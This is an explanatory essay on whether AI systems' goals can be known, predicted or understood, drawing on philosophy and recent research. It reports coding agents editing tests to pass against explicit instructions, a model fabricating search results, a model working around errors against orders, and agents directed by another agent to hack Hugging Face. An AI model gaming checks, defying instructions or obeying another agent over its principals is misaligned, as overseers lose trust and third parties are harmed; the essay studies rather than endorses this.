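# Whether an AI's Goals Can Be Understood or Predicted

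## What does it mean to know an AI's goals?

An artificial agent is a computer system that takes an action, observes the result and chooses its next action accordingly. A goal is a state of affairs that an agent organises its behaviour to bring about. Philosophers dispute whether having a goal requires an inner representation of it, and some doubt that present AI systems have goals at all. Those who accept that these systems have goals disagree about whether people can find out what they are. Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that an AI's goals are opaque, meaning that observers cannot understand them with the available evidence and methods. A few hold that the goals are unknowable in principle, meaning that no evidence or method could ever reveal them.

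How strong these claims are depends on what knowing a goal involves. A small case from software testing is a useful place to start.

### An edited test

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave coding agents programming tasks that could not be completed legitimately. They took the tasks from existing benchmarks, where each has a written specification and a set of tests (short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should). They then changed the tests to contradict the specification. Code that follows the specification fails these tests, so an agent that passes must have worked around the specification. The agents could read and edit the test files. They were told, in capital letters, not to modify the tests, and were also told to stop and point out any test that looked wrong.

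One agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, an early-2025 language model from Anthropic. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then train further to act as an assistant or agent. The agent encountered a test in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, which asserted that a class stored in an object and the same class stored in a copy of that object are different. In Python they are the same. The agent reversed the assertion and added a comment explaining this. The code could then pass the test.

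Several explanations of the agent's goals fit this act. It may have aimed only for a passing result and treated the test as an obstacle. It may have aimed for correct software and fixed a test that really was wrong. It may have been trying to satisfy its user and guessed that the user would prefer a finished job to an interruption. Or it may have misunderstood the request, taking the ban on editing to cover only changes that weaken sound tests. Philosophers of science use the term underdetermination for cases like this, where the same evidence fits several incompatible hypotheses.

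Further evidence narrows the possible explanations somewhat. In another task, a test required different outputs from identical inputs, and the same model added a counter to the program so that the second call returned a different value from the first. An agent that cared only about correct software would be unlikely to do that, since the counter serves no purpose outside the test. Cheating also depended on how the instructions were worded. On one set of tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions and 1% of the time when told to stop if a test was flawed. The same change lowered the rate for o3, another OpenAI model, from above 85% to 33%. GPT-5's steep drop suggests that much of its cheating came from how it read the request, although a model that wanted to pass the tests but gave explicit orders priority would show the same drop. Zhong and colleagues leave such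 questions open. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 cited "backward compatibility" to justify code that contradicted its task, and they say it is unclear whether the model made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

The difference matters in practice because a confused system and a subversive one need different fixes. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating such incidents, collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour turned out to have a benign explanation. In one, testers planted defamatory material about Anthropic in Claude Opus 4.5's web search results, and the model made up other results, which looked like deception. Anthropic's investigation indicated that the model had mistaken the material for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, and that it had been trained to ignore such text.

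### Four things that people call an AI's goal

Some of the difficulty is that "goal" can mean four different things. The *intended goal* is what the developers wanted, in this case working software. The *instruction* is the text the agent received, in this case to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop if a test is wrong. The *rewarded goal* is whatever the scoring rule in training counted as success, which for coding agents is usually passing tests. The *acquired goal* is what the finished system actually pursues.

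In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) makes similar distinctions and describes how the four come to differ. Developers write a specification that captures their intentions imperfectly, and human or automated raters then score behaviour against it, also imperfectly. If the specification requires honesty but the raters cannot always detect a lie, training will sometimes reward the appearance of honesty. The system might end up with the written goal, the intended one, a partial version of either, a goal of scoring well, or some proxy that happened to correlate with high scores. It might also pursue different goals in different circumstances.

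An AI doesn't always get its instructions from a person. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents set about hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Another AI agent had given them that goal, as Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety*.

People can ask developers what they intended, and anyone with access can read the instruction and the scoring rule. The dispute is therefore about whether people can know the goal the AI has acquired. Confident statements about an AI's purpose often describe the developers' intention, the instruction or the scoring rule instead.

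An agent's acquired goals can be final, meaning that it pursues them for their own sake, or instrumental, meaning that they help it reach something else. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of filing a tax return, a common instrumental goal for humans. People do not normally have a drive to file, but filing averts trouble that would get in the way of much else. An observer who mistook filing for a final goal would expect people to keep doing it after taxes were abolished. A coding agent could pursue passing tests as a final goal or as a means to approval. An agent that wants approval would have a reason not to edit a test once it learns that this would anger its user, whereas an agent whose final goal is passing might still edit it.

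### How a text predictor becomes an agent

Training explains why the acquired goal can differ from the other three. Developers first train a neural network to predict text. They show it vast amounts of text, and at each point the network gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). An automatic procedure then adjusts the network's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next more probable. If *s*(*x*) is the probability that the model gives to a text *x*, training lowers the average of −log *s*(*x*), a quantity Levine calls surprise. The resulting model can continue a legal brief or a villain's monologue equally well.

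Developers next train the model to follow instructions, give answers that people prefer, and sometimes show a particular personality. Anthropic compares the resulting network to an author who can simulate many characters, one of which is the assistant that users meet. It calls this account the persona selection model.

The model then undergoes reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. For software, as *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains, developers usually take a public code repository as it stood before someone fixed a known fault. They give the model a description of the fault, then check its work with hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. If the tests pass, training strengthens whatever the model did, whether it was a real repair or a trick that satisfies the tests, such as special-casing the test inputs or making the program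 exit early with a success status.

Engineers turn the model into an agent by connecting it to a program that runs its output as commands and returns the results as new text. In the *ImpossibleBench* experiments, this loop could run for 50 turns on the larger tasks.

Nobody writes an AI's acquired goal down as code. Engineers write the network's architecture, the procedure that adjusts its weights and the script that awards the score. They may also write a long document about how the model should behave and use it in scoring. What the finished system does then depends on its weights, which contain no written instruction such as "pass the tests". Knowing the reward is not enough to identify the goal either. Levine notes that a system often does not adopt its reward as its own aim, especially in conditions unlike those of its training. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* gives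 a reason for the uncertainty. Researchers variously expect AIs that seek reward, AIs with a patchwork of context-dependent habits and AIs with almost arbitrary long-term goals, and all three would behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours.

### The intentional stance

People had a method for predicting goal-directed machines long before language models existed. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways a person playing chess against a computer could try to predict its moves. From the *physical stance*, the player would trace the machine's electrical state through the laws of nature. This is possible in principle, but there are too many variables to do it in practice. From the *design stance*, the player would follow the program's instructions and assume that every part functions as it should. By 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers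 to predict this way.

That leaves the *intentional stance*. The player treats the computer as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them, and predicts that it will make the best move given certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence), constraints (the rules and the position) and information. Dennett does not require the player to decide whether the machine really has beliefs. He treats the choice of stance as a practical one, judged by whether the predictions come true often enough to be useful.

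He also calls these predictions "very precarious". They fail if the player misjudges the computer's goals or information, if several moves are equally good, or if the player is too weak at chess to find the best move. A flaw in the program can also make them fail, because the stance assumes a good design.

The edited test shows another weakness of the intentional stance, which can predict the same action from different goals. An agent that wants passing tests and believes it can edit them would edit the test, and so would an agent that wants correct software and believes the test is faulty. Which desires we ascribe to an agent therefore depends on which beliefs we ascribe to it, and vice versa. Dennett accepts this circularity. He imagines explorers working out what the inhabitants of a distant planet want, and he uses natural selection to constrain their guesses, since whatever evolved there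 must mostly act in ways that help it survive and reproduce. The nearest equivalent for a trained model is the reward, which is a weaker constraint for the reasons Levine and Redwood Research give.

An observer can separate the two hypotheses by changing the situation, for example by giving the agent a valid test that it cannot pass honestly. The agent should cheat again if it wants passing tests, but leave the test alone if it wants correct software. Investigators of AI behaviour now work roughly this way. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* takes a view close to Dennett's and defines motivations as simple, easily described factors that help explain a model's behaviour across various contexts.

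### Naming, predicting and understanding

Knowing an agent's goal can mean being able to *name* it, to *predict* what the agent will do in new situations, or to *understand* why the agent would want it.

Dennett's chess player can easily name the computer's goal but may still fail to predict its next move. It is also possible to predict a model's behavior without knowing its goal. For example, anyone who has read the results of Zhong and colleagues can predict that GPT-5, in the same set-up, would cheat on roughly half of one group of tasks. *From personas to intentions*, a research proposal on AI motives, suggests that what drives a model might even be hard to summarize in plain language, as an author's style is, but still have a mathematical description that predicts the model's behavior.

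Understanding an AI's goal is different from being able to state it or predict behavior from it. Bostrom imagines an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. The goal is simple to state, and we can predict some of the AI's behavior, such as resisting interruptions to its counting, but hardly anyone could say what would be attractive about the goal. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except on Tuesdays, and who will always choose agony on a Tuesday over a twinge on any other day. His choices are easy to predict even though his indifference is baffling. The edited test is the opposite case. Ambition, tidiness and eagerness to please are all familiar motives that could explain it, but the observer doesn't know which explanation is true.

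A nearly correct description of an AI's goal can still mislead us about its behaviour. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve a fundraising email for a company whose files revealed that its main client used the product to surveil an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed its concerns in the email in 65% of runs. That rate fell to 35% when the experimenters removed the ethically troubling content, a larger drop than any other single change produced, so ethical concern seems to be the main motive. But the model disclosed its concerns in 88% of runs when the email was going to the company's board, 29% when it was going to a reporter, and 11% when it was going to landlords. Nobody would expect this pattern from ethical concern alone, and the recipient's financial stake evidently mattered too.

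### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that an AI's goals cannot be known can mean three things: that nobody currently knows the goals of existing systems, that nobody can predict a system's goals before it exists, or that no evidence could ever reveal them. The third claim implies the first two, but neither of them implies the third. A goal may be unknown only because nobody has investigated it well, and a goal that developers failed to predict may become clear once the system is running.

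Researchers would have evidence against the claim about the present if they could name a goal of an existing system, use it to predict behavior in situations the system has not yet met, and see those predictions come true where rival hypotheses fail. There are partial examples. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes giving Kimi K2 Thinking a small coding job that hundreds of old errors could block. In 13% of runs, the model worked around the errors, against its instructions. The researchers suspected that it was simply reluctant to do the work, predicted that fewer errors would lead to fewer workarounds, and found that they did. They also found no signs that the model was hiding what it had done, though they concede that it may have noticed the test. *Model Incrimination*, which reports the same disposition, acknowledges that researchers have no ground truth about why a model acts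 and must rely on agreement between independent experiments. So the claim already fails for one modest disposition in one setting, but identifying a final goal that would govern a system's behavior in unfamiliar circumstances is a much larger task.

The claim about prediction would weaken if researchers could repeatedly and correctly forecast an AI's goals from a description of its training process before training began. Levine treats a theory that could do this as a future advance. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland recalls that he and his co-authors gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals in their scenario of AI development. Bostrom is more hopeful and lists three routes to prediction: competent designers may succeed in building in the goal they want, a digital copy of a human brain may inherit the original's motives, and almost any final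 goal gives an agent reason to seek certain means, such as its own survival. The first route helps only if designers can install a chosen goal, which is in doubt for systems that acquire their goals in training.

A single clear success would refute the claim that no AI's goals can be known, even in principle. To establish that claim, its defenders need more than a record of failed attempts. They would have to show that two incompatible goals could both fit everything an investigator might ever examine: the system's behaviour in every possible situation, its internal computation and the full history of its training. Formal results show that behaviour alone is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a set of beliefs, but they do not cover internal computation or training history.

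## Does an AI have settled goals to be known?

Anyone who claims that an AI's goals are unknowable assumes that it has some. But an AI may have no goals, or its goals may be indeterminate, meaning that even a complete account of the system would not settle which goals it has. In either case, no fact about what the system wants would be hidden from an investigator. Whether this is possible depends on what a goal is, and philosophers have given three answers that matter for language models.

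### Inner causes, interpretations and characters

*Realists* about goals hold that a goal is an inner state that causes behaviour. The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the classic argument for a causal view in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). Suppose a woman has two good reasons to sell her house, that it is too big and that she needs the money, but sells it for only one of them. Both reasons are consistent with the sale, but on Davidson's view she acted on the one that caused her to sell. A realist would say that something in the network likewise caused the coding agent to reverse an assertion in a test, and that if that cause was a goal, the agent had that goal even if nobody ever finds it.

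*Interpretivists* hold that a system's goals are whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. Dennett's intentional stance is one version of this view. Davidson and the philosopher David Lewis each developed another, in separate papers titled *Radical Interpretation* (1973 and 1974). Davidson's interpreter knows neither a speaker's language nor the speaker's beliefs, and works out both by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world, an assumption philosophers call charity. Lewis's interpreter starts with every physical fact about a man named Karl and has to derive his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words.

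Both philosophers thought this was compatible with inner causes. Davidson kept his view that reasons are causes, and Lewis took beliefs and desires to be inner states with a certain causal role. They disagree with stricter realists about what makes an inner state a desire for one thing rather than another. For an interpretivist, that depends on the state's place in the best account of everything the agent does. If two accounts tie for best, there may be nothing further to discover about what the agent wants.

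The third answer applies to language models in particular. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and two colleagues describe a chatbot as a system that plays characters. On this view, the network that produces a character has no wishes, even if the character does. Anthropic's comparison of a network to an author is closely related.

Shanahan and colleagues give the example of Twenty Questions. A human player thinks of an object at the start and answers questions about it. A language model can answer the questions without having settled on an object, then name one that fits its earlier answers when the user gives up. If the user regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that fits equally well. So before the reveal, there was no fact about which object the model had in mind. A character's wishes could be unsettled in the same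 way, when several characters with different wishes all fit the conversation so far. Even so, Shanahan and colleagues warn that a system playing a character who fears for its survival could still do as much damage as a person with that fear. The more firmly later training holds a network to one character, the less it matters to an observer whether a goal belongs to the character or to the network.

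### Quine's translator

The American philosopher W. V. Quine made the best-known argument that there can be no fact about what someone means. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagines a linguist studying an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its present stage. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after translating the word for "same", and any of the three meanings would fit the answer if that word were translated to match.

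Quine concluded that linguists could write incompatible translation manuals that all fit everything the speakers are disposed to say in any circumstances, and that no fact would make one manual right. This is a stronger claim than underdetermination, because when the evidence fits two theories in physics, one of them may still be true. Quine held that the incompatible manuals would still fit even if the linguist knew every physical fact.

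Ascribing a desire to a machine also involves translation, since the observer has to put the desire into human words. Bostrom's AI that counts the grains of sand on Boracay could equally be described as counting the undetached halves of grains and dividing by two. Both descriptions fit everything it would ever do. If Quine is right, neither is the true one, and the question of which goal is the AI's "real" one has no answer at this level of detail.

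Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Lewis took it on faith that enough constraints on interpretation would leave one solution, and said that a proof of two perfect solutions would show that some constraint was missing. Davidson accepted some indeterminacy and compared it to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, where different numbers record the same temperature. Dennett built a small crossword with two complete solutions to show that two interpretations can fit equally well. Such crosswords are hard to construct, and the difficulty increases with their size.

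Mathematicians have begun to study a related question about concepts. Levine asks whether an alien mind could make the same predictions as a human one but divide the world into concepts that human concepts cannot express. He cites work by John Wentworth and David Lorell on "natural latents", which gives conditions under which two models that predict equally well must have hidden variables that translate into each other. Where those conditions hold, humans could understand the alien concepts. But the result concerns how minds describe the world, and would not by itself show what a mind wants from it.

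### Objections to measuring goal-directedness

Researchers who try to measure goals have to take a position on some of these questions. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that any such measure can capture only how well the researcher's formal model fits the system, not an objective property of the system itself.

The main behavioural account that Rajcic and Søgaard criticise is a definition that Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. On their definition, a decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that one can predict the decision well by supposing that it optimises that function. A mouse in a maze that keeps heading for the cheese scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low. Rajcic and Søgaard consider what happens when the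 cheese is removed. Every path is then equally good, so a mouse that searches for cheese looks the same as one with no interest in it. MacDermott's measure gives both mice zero, which is also the highest score that any behaviour could earn in that maze. The result is the same if a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it turns.

These are technical faults, and Rajcic and Søgaard think that researchers could repair them, for instance by first measuring what an agent can do and then how much of that ability it uses. They see a bigger problem in deciding how specifically to describe a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and an observer can always add another condition to the description. Other agents also make goals harder to identify. With two mice in the maze, the best move for each depends on the other, and a mouse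 that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Game theory offers ways to handle such cases, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Measuring goals from a system's internals faces different objections. Two systems can pursue the same goal through different internal mechanisms, so a detector that works on one may fail on the other. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system. For example, a mouse can learn to find cheese while representing its target only as something yellow.

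Rajcic and Søgaard support this with an experiment. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. They concede that the detection method may be at fault, and the result is weak evidence for their general conclusion. The two tasks used data from different distributions, so running each network on a few examples would probably have revealed more than its weights did.

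The fact that several interpretations can fit is also not enough to show that goals are in "the eye of the beholder." An observer chooses which hypotheses to compare, but not which of them predicts best. Dennett made this point in *Real Patterns* (1991), arguing that a pattern is real if using it lets someone predict better than they could without it. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that measures of goal-directedness can be useful tools. Their objection about grain still stands, because an experiment can distinguish two descriptions of a goal only if it includes a situation where they predict different behavior.

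### Combining behaviour with internal evidence

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to answer some of these objections by using both kinds of evidence on one system. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, a map of a square grid with walls and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, with six wall densities. The researchers made ten grids for each combination of size and density, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

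The model chose an optimal step 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping start and finish, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken steps went towards it. Someone who knew only the instruction would not have predicted these detours. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games.

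A wrong step might mean that the model was not pursuing the goal, or that it was mistaken about the map. To tell these apart, the researchers trained probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a network's activations (the numbers it computes). Using activations recorded before the model began to reason, the best probe recovered what was in each cell with about 70% accuracy. It identified walls poorly, but on average it placed the model and the goal within two cells of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong on the real grid would have been optimal on the decoded map. Many failures could therefore come from false beliefs about the map rather than a missing goal.

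The figure needs some caution because, with only four possible moves, an inaccurate map will make some errors look optimal by chance. The decoded map also fit the model's steps slightly less well overall than the real grid did, with 82.5% of steps optimal on the map and about 87% on the grid. When the researchers altered activations to move the goal or the model on the internal map, behaviour changed only if they intervened at every layer of the network at once. So they found internal information that correlates with pursuing a goal, but they have not shown that the decoded states cause the behaviour, as a realist would require. They had also supplied the goal themselves in the prompt. The study shows that researchers can sometimes separate a system's goal from its beliefs when they already know which goal to look for.

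### Coherent rankings and shifting answers

Another approach is to test whether a model's preferences are consistent, without proposing a goal in advance. Consistency matters because of a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine presents. If an agent can compare any two gambles (completeness), has no circular preferences (transitivity), and meets two further conditions on how it treats probabilities, then it chooses as if it were maximising the average value of some utility function. An agent that prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* has no such function, and will pay to trade round the circle, ending up poorer.

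Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put 23 language models to this kind of test. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked each model over and over which of two it would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers swapped the order of the options and pooled the answers, so that a model which always says "A" counts as indifferent. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with an average *μ* and a variance *σ*², so that the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

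P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ turns the gap between the two utilities into a probability between 0 and 1. If one set of numbers predicts a model's choices well, its preferences are close to a single consistent ranking.

The fit improved as models grew more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle, whereas random choices would produce one in a quarter of triples. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". They also report that some of these values are disturbing. By their calculation, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

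Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested that last finding by changing the answer options. They had GPT-4o compare lives from 11 countries on a four-point scale that forced it to favour one side, and again on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. GPT-4o showed unequal preferences on the four-point scale, much as Mazeika and colleagues had reported, but on the five-point scale it chose "no preference" in 100% of comparisons.

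Khan and colleagues found similar shifts when they put 180 opinion-survey questions to five leading models. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1). In a mock hiring task, the models also compared cover letters rewritten to express different cultural values. Requiring the models to explain a rating before giving it moved the average by 0.77, on a scale from −1 to 1, for letters that differed in long-term or short-term outlook, but by only 0.015 for letters that differed in attitudes to hierarchy.

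The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Khan and colleagues did not retest the 500 outcomes, and their experiment does not refute the finding about circular preferences. They show that a model that ranks options consistently when forced to choose may not act on that ranking when it can decline to choose. The five-point answers don't reliably show the model's values either, because developers train models to say that all lives are equal, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny a bias when asked directly. Both studies rely mostly on what models say they prefer, and both used models from early 2025 or before.

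Role-play could explain both results. A network that has learned how an assistant would rank possible outcomes could produce a consistent ranking without wanting any of them. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the rankings of different large models grow more alike, and they suggest that shared training text is the cause. We would expect this convergence if the models had all learned much the same character.

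### Systematic and scattered failures

Preferences on a questionnaire may say little about what happens when an AI goes wrong in the course of its work. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They ran each model at least 30 times on the same question and split its error into two parts:

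error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has only bias. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which ranges from 0 when every failure is alike to 1 when failures follow no pattern.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Even among repeated attempts at a single question, the longer half scattered more than the shorter half, although their accuracy was similar. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, failed more consistently than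 smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their failures were as scattered or more so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers infer that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

Critics disputed the study's conclusions more than its measurements. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the measure of incoherence is only a ratio, so a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent even though it almost never errs. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) offers a different explanation for the link between incoherence and the length of reasoning. Short chains of reasoning may be able to justify fewer of the answers to a question than long chains can, which would be a fact about the questions, not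 the models. In the comments on RobertM's essay, one of the study's authors agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word for what they measured and that some of the writing overstated the study's implications for superintelligence. Another author defended the central result and argued that an AI whose wrong goals differ from run to run is safer than one that always has the same wrong goal.

The study by Hägele and colleagues supports less than its title suggests about whether AIs have settled goals. A model that gives scattered wrong answers to a physics question may have the goal of answering correctly every time but lack the skill, just as an archer whose arrows land all around the bull's-eye still has a target. The tasks also had clear correct answers, and the researchers believe the scoring rules matched what the developers intended. Where the scoring rule is itself wrong, they say they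 would worry about consistent failure coming to dominate as models improve.

### What indeterminacy does to prediction

If two descriptions of an AI's goals imply the same behaviour, an observer can predict the AI equally well with either. Quine's rival translation manuals agree about everything the speaker would ever say, and an observer who expects the AI on Boracay to count half-grains will foresee the same actions as one who expects it to count grains. Similarly, Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem fixes utility functions only up to a change of scale, so doubling every number or adding ten to it changes no choices. Levine shows how to rewrite a utility function over observations as a probability distribution over the observations an agent would like to receive. The two look like different kinds of goal but lead to the same choices, provided that the agent puts no extra value on information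 for its own sake. Someone who wants to understand the agent as well as predict it may still feel that something is missing.

A goal's vagueness does not hinder prediction until its possible meanings call for different actions. Someone who knows that an assistant aims at "satisfied users" can predict most of its ordinary work, but not what it would do if it could change what satisfies people. If training never settled whether the goal favors doing that, studying the assistant's present goal more closely will not settle it either. The assistant would still do something, and testers could find out what by putting it in a realistic simulation of the choice.

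Goals that vary with the setting or the character are a more serious obstacle, because they undermine any forecast that assumes a goal seen in one situation will hold in another. Someone who had seen GPT-4o favor some lives over others in forced choices would have expected the same inequality on the five-point scale, but there was none. The variation can be regular, though, and an observer who knows how the form of the question matters can predict GPT-4o's answers on that scale perfectly. Prediction is hardest in situations unlike any that researchers have studied, because nobody knows which character or ranking will appear.

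Variation between runs limits prediction even in familiar situations, since we can know how often a model does something without knowing what it will do next. For small, repeatable tasks, the averages may be enough. Hägele and colleagues found that when they pooled several of o4-mini's answers to a question, variance fell in proportion to the number pooled. They add that this is impractical for an agent acting in the world, because people usually can't undo what it did and let it try again.

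## Why might a machine's goals be harder to understand than a person's?

Suppose that an AI does have goals and keeps them from one run to the next. People might still find them harder to understand than another person's goals, because of the way people usually understand one another. The argument for this is older than language models, and it has four steps:

1. People work out one another's goals largely by using their own minds as models.
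2. This works because human minds are alike, having a common biology and evolutionary history.
3. An artificial agent need not share that biology or history.
4. So people who use their own minds to model an artificial agent may get its goals wrong without noticing.

The conclusion applies to only one method of discovering goals. Other methods might still work, so it doesn't follow that an AI's goals are unknowable. But the argument would explain how someone could feel sure of a machine's motives and be completely wrong about them.

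### How people read one another

*Simulation theory* is the idea that people use their own minds as models of other people's. Jane Heal and Robert Gordon each put forward the modern version in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates it with a game of chess. To predict her opponent's next move, a player imagines having the opponent's beliefs and aims, decides what she would do, and expects the opponent to do the same. She can do this without knowing anything general about how chess players think.

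The main rival is *theory-theory*, which holds that people reason from a large, mostly unspoken body of knowledge about how beliefs, desires and actions fit together. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* compares this knowledge to the everyday physics people use to reason about objects. Suppose Steve wants a banana and believes there are none at home but some at the shop. An observer who knows this can infer that Steve has gone to the shop, without imagining what it is like to want a banana.

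If theory-theory is right, the argument is weaker. A theory about humans may be false of machines, but people can correct it when its predictions fail, or learn a new one for a new kind of thing. Simulation is harder to correct because, even if someone feeds unfamiliar beliefs and desires into the process, a human mind still turns them into a decision.

Simulation may also be better at predicting actions from goals than at finding the goals. Someone who knows that an AI wants to count grains of sand can imagine wanting the same thing and work out what it would do. This helps much less when they have to guess what the AI wants.

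People probably use both methods. Roush (2016) says that people can clearly reason about minds from a theory. She adds that the discovery of mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both to performing an action and to seeing another perform it, made it plausible that people sometimes simulate other minds too. The evidence therefore doesn't support the word "largely" in the first step. If people rely on simulation only some of the time, they risk projecting their own motives onto machines, but they can also reason from a theory.

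### Why human minds are alike

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky supports the second step with an argument from genetics. Yudkowsky (2006) imagines an adaptation that needs ten genes, each carried independently by half the population. An individual has all ten with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Natural selection can do little with an adaptation that works so rarely, so a sexually reproducing species can evolve complex machinery only if nearly all its members have the parts. Yudkowsky thinks this explains why people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise. He also says that they show these emotions with the same facial expressions, though some psychologists dispute this.

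This argument concerns the machinery of motivation, and people with the same machinery can want very different things. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong illustrates this with a list that includes saints, serial killers, firefighters and the crowds who once enjoyed public executions. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a companion page to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that people have died from assuming that someone else would act as they would. Shared machinery mostly provides a familiar range of motives. A person who would never kill for revenge still knows what anger is, and can consider revenge as an explanation for someone else's killing.

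An artificial agent might have none of the mental machinery that people share. Yudkowsky suggests that two AI designs could differ from each other more than a human differs from a petunia. Bostrom thinks that an AI could be much less like us than an alien. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury, temperature or offspring, because creatures that ignored such things would tend to die out. An AI need not care about any of them for its own sake.

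### The bug-eyed monster

Bostrom illustrates projection with a passage from Yudkowsky about old science-fiction magazine covers. These sometimes showed a "bug-eyed monster", a giant insect-like alien, carrying off a woman in a torn dress. An alien with a separate evolutionary history would have no reason to find a human woman attractive. Yudkowsky thinks the artists treated attractiveness as a property of the woman herself, like her height, and never considered the monster's point of view. He doubts that they reasoned that all minds have similar tastes.

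In the original chapter, Yudkowsky imagines an artist defending the picture. The artist says an alien who met humans would notice that their skin is softer than a shell, and would re-engineer itself to prefer soft skin. But an alien that likes shells has no reason to want that change. The artist has only moved the human preference to an earlier point in the story, where it is harder to see. Predictions about AI can go wrong in the same way. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* gives the example of an AI that turns on humanity because it resents having worked without pay. This prediction assumes the AI would have a human sense of fairness and desire for revenge.

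Yudkowsky also cites experimental evidence that people project without realising it. In 1996 the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil asked people about God, then had them retell or answer questions about short stories in which God acts. The participants said that God could be in many places and attend to many things at once, but their retellings and answers suggested a God who was in one place and did one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer with sensors covering every square centimetre of the earth, and made the same mistake, though less often. The experiment shows that people can believe a computer is unlike a human and still imagine it as one, but it supports the fourth step only indirectly, because it tested how people picture a mind's abilities rather than its motives.

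### Wittgenstein's lion and Nagel's bat

Some philosophers have suggested that a machine's goals could be hard to understand even if we avoid careless projection. Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in *Philosophical Investigations*, "If a lion could talk we would not understand him." Murray Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, takes this to mean that understanding depends on a shared form of life, which includes an organism's biology, values and culture. On this reading, we would not understand the lion because its form of life is so different from ours, even though we live on the same planet. Shanahan asks how much harder it would be to understand an AI whose thinking was different in kind from ours, not just faster.

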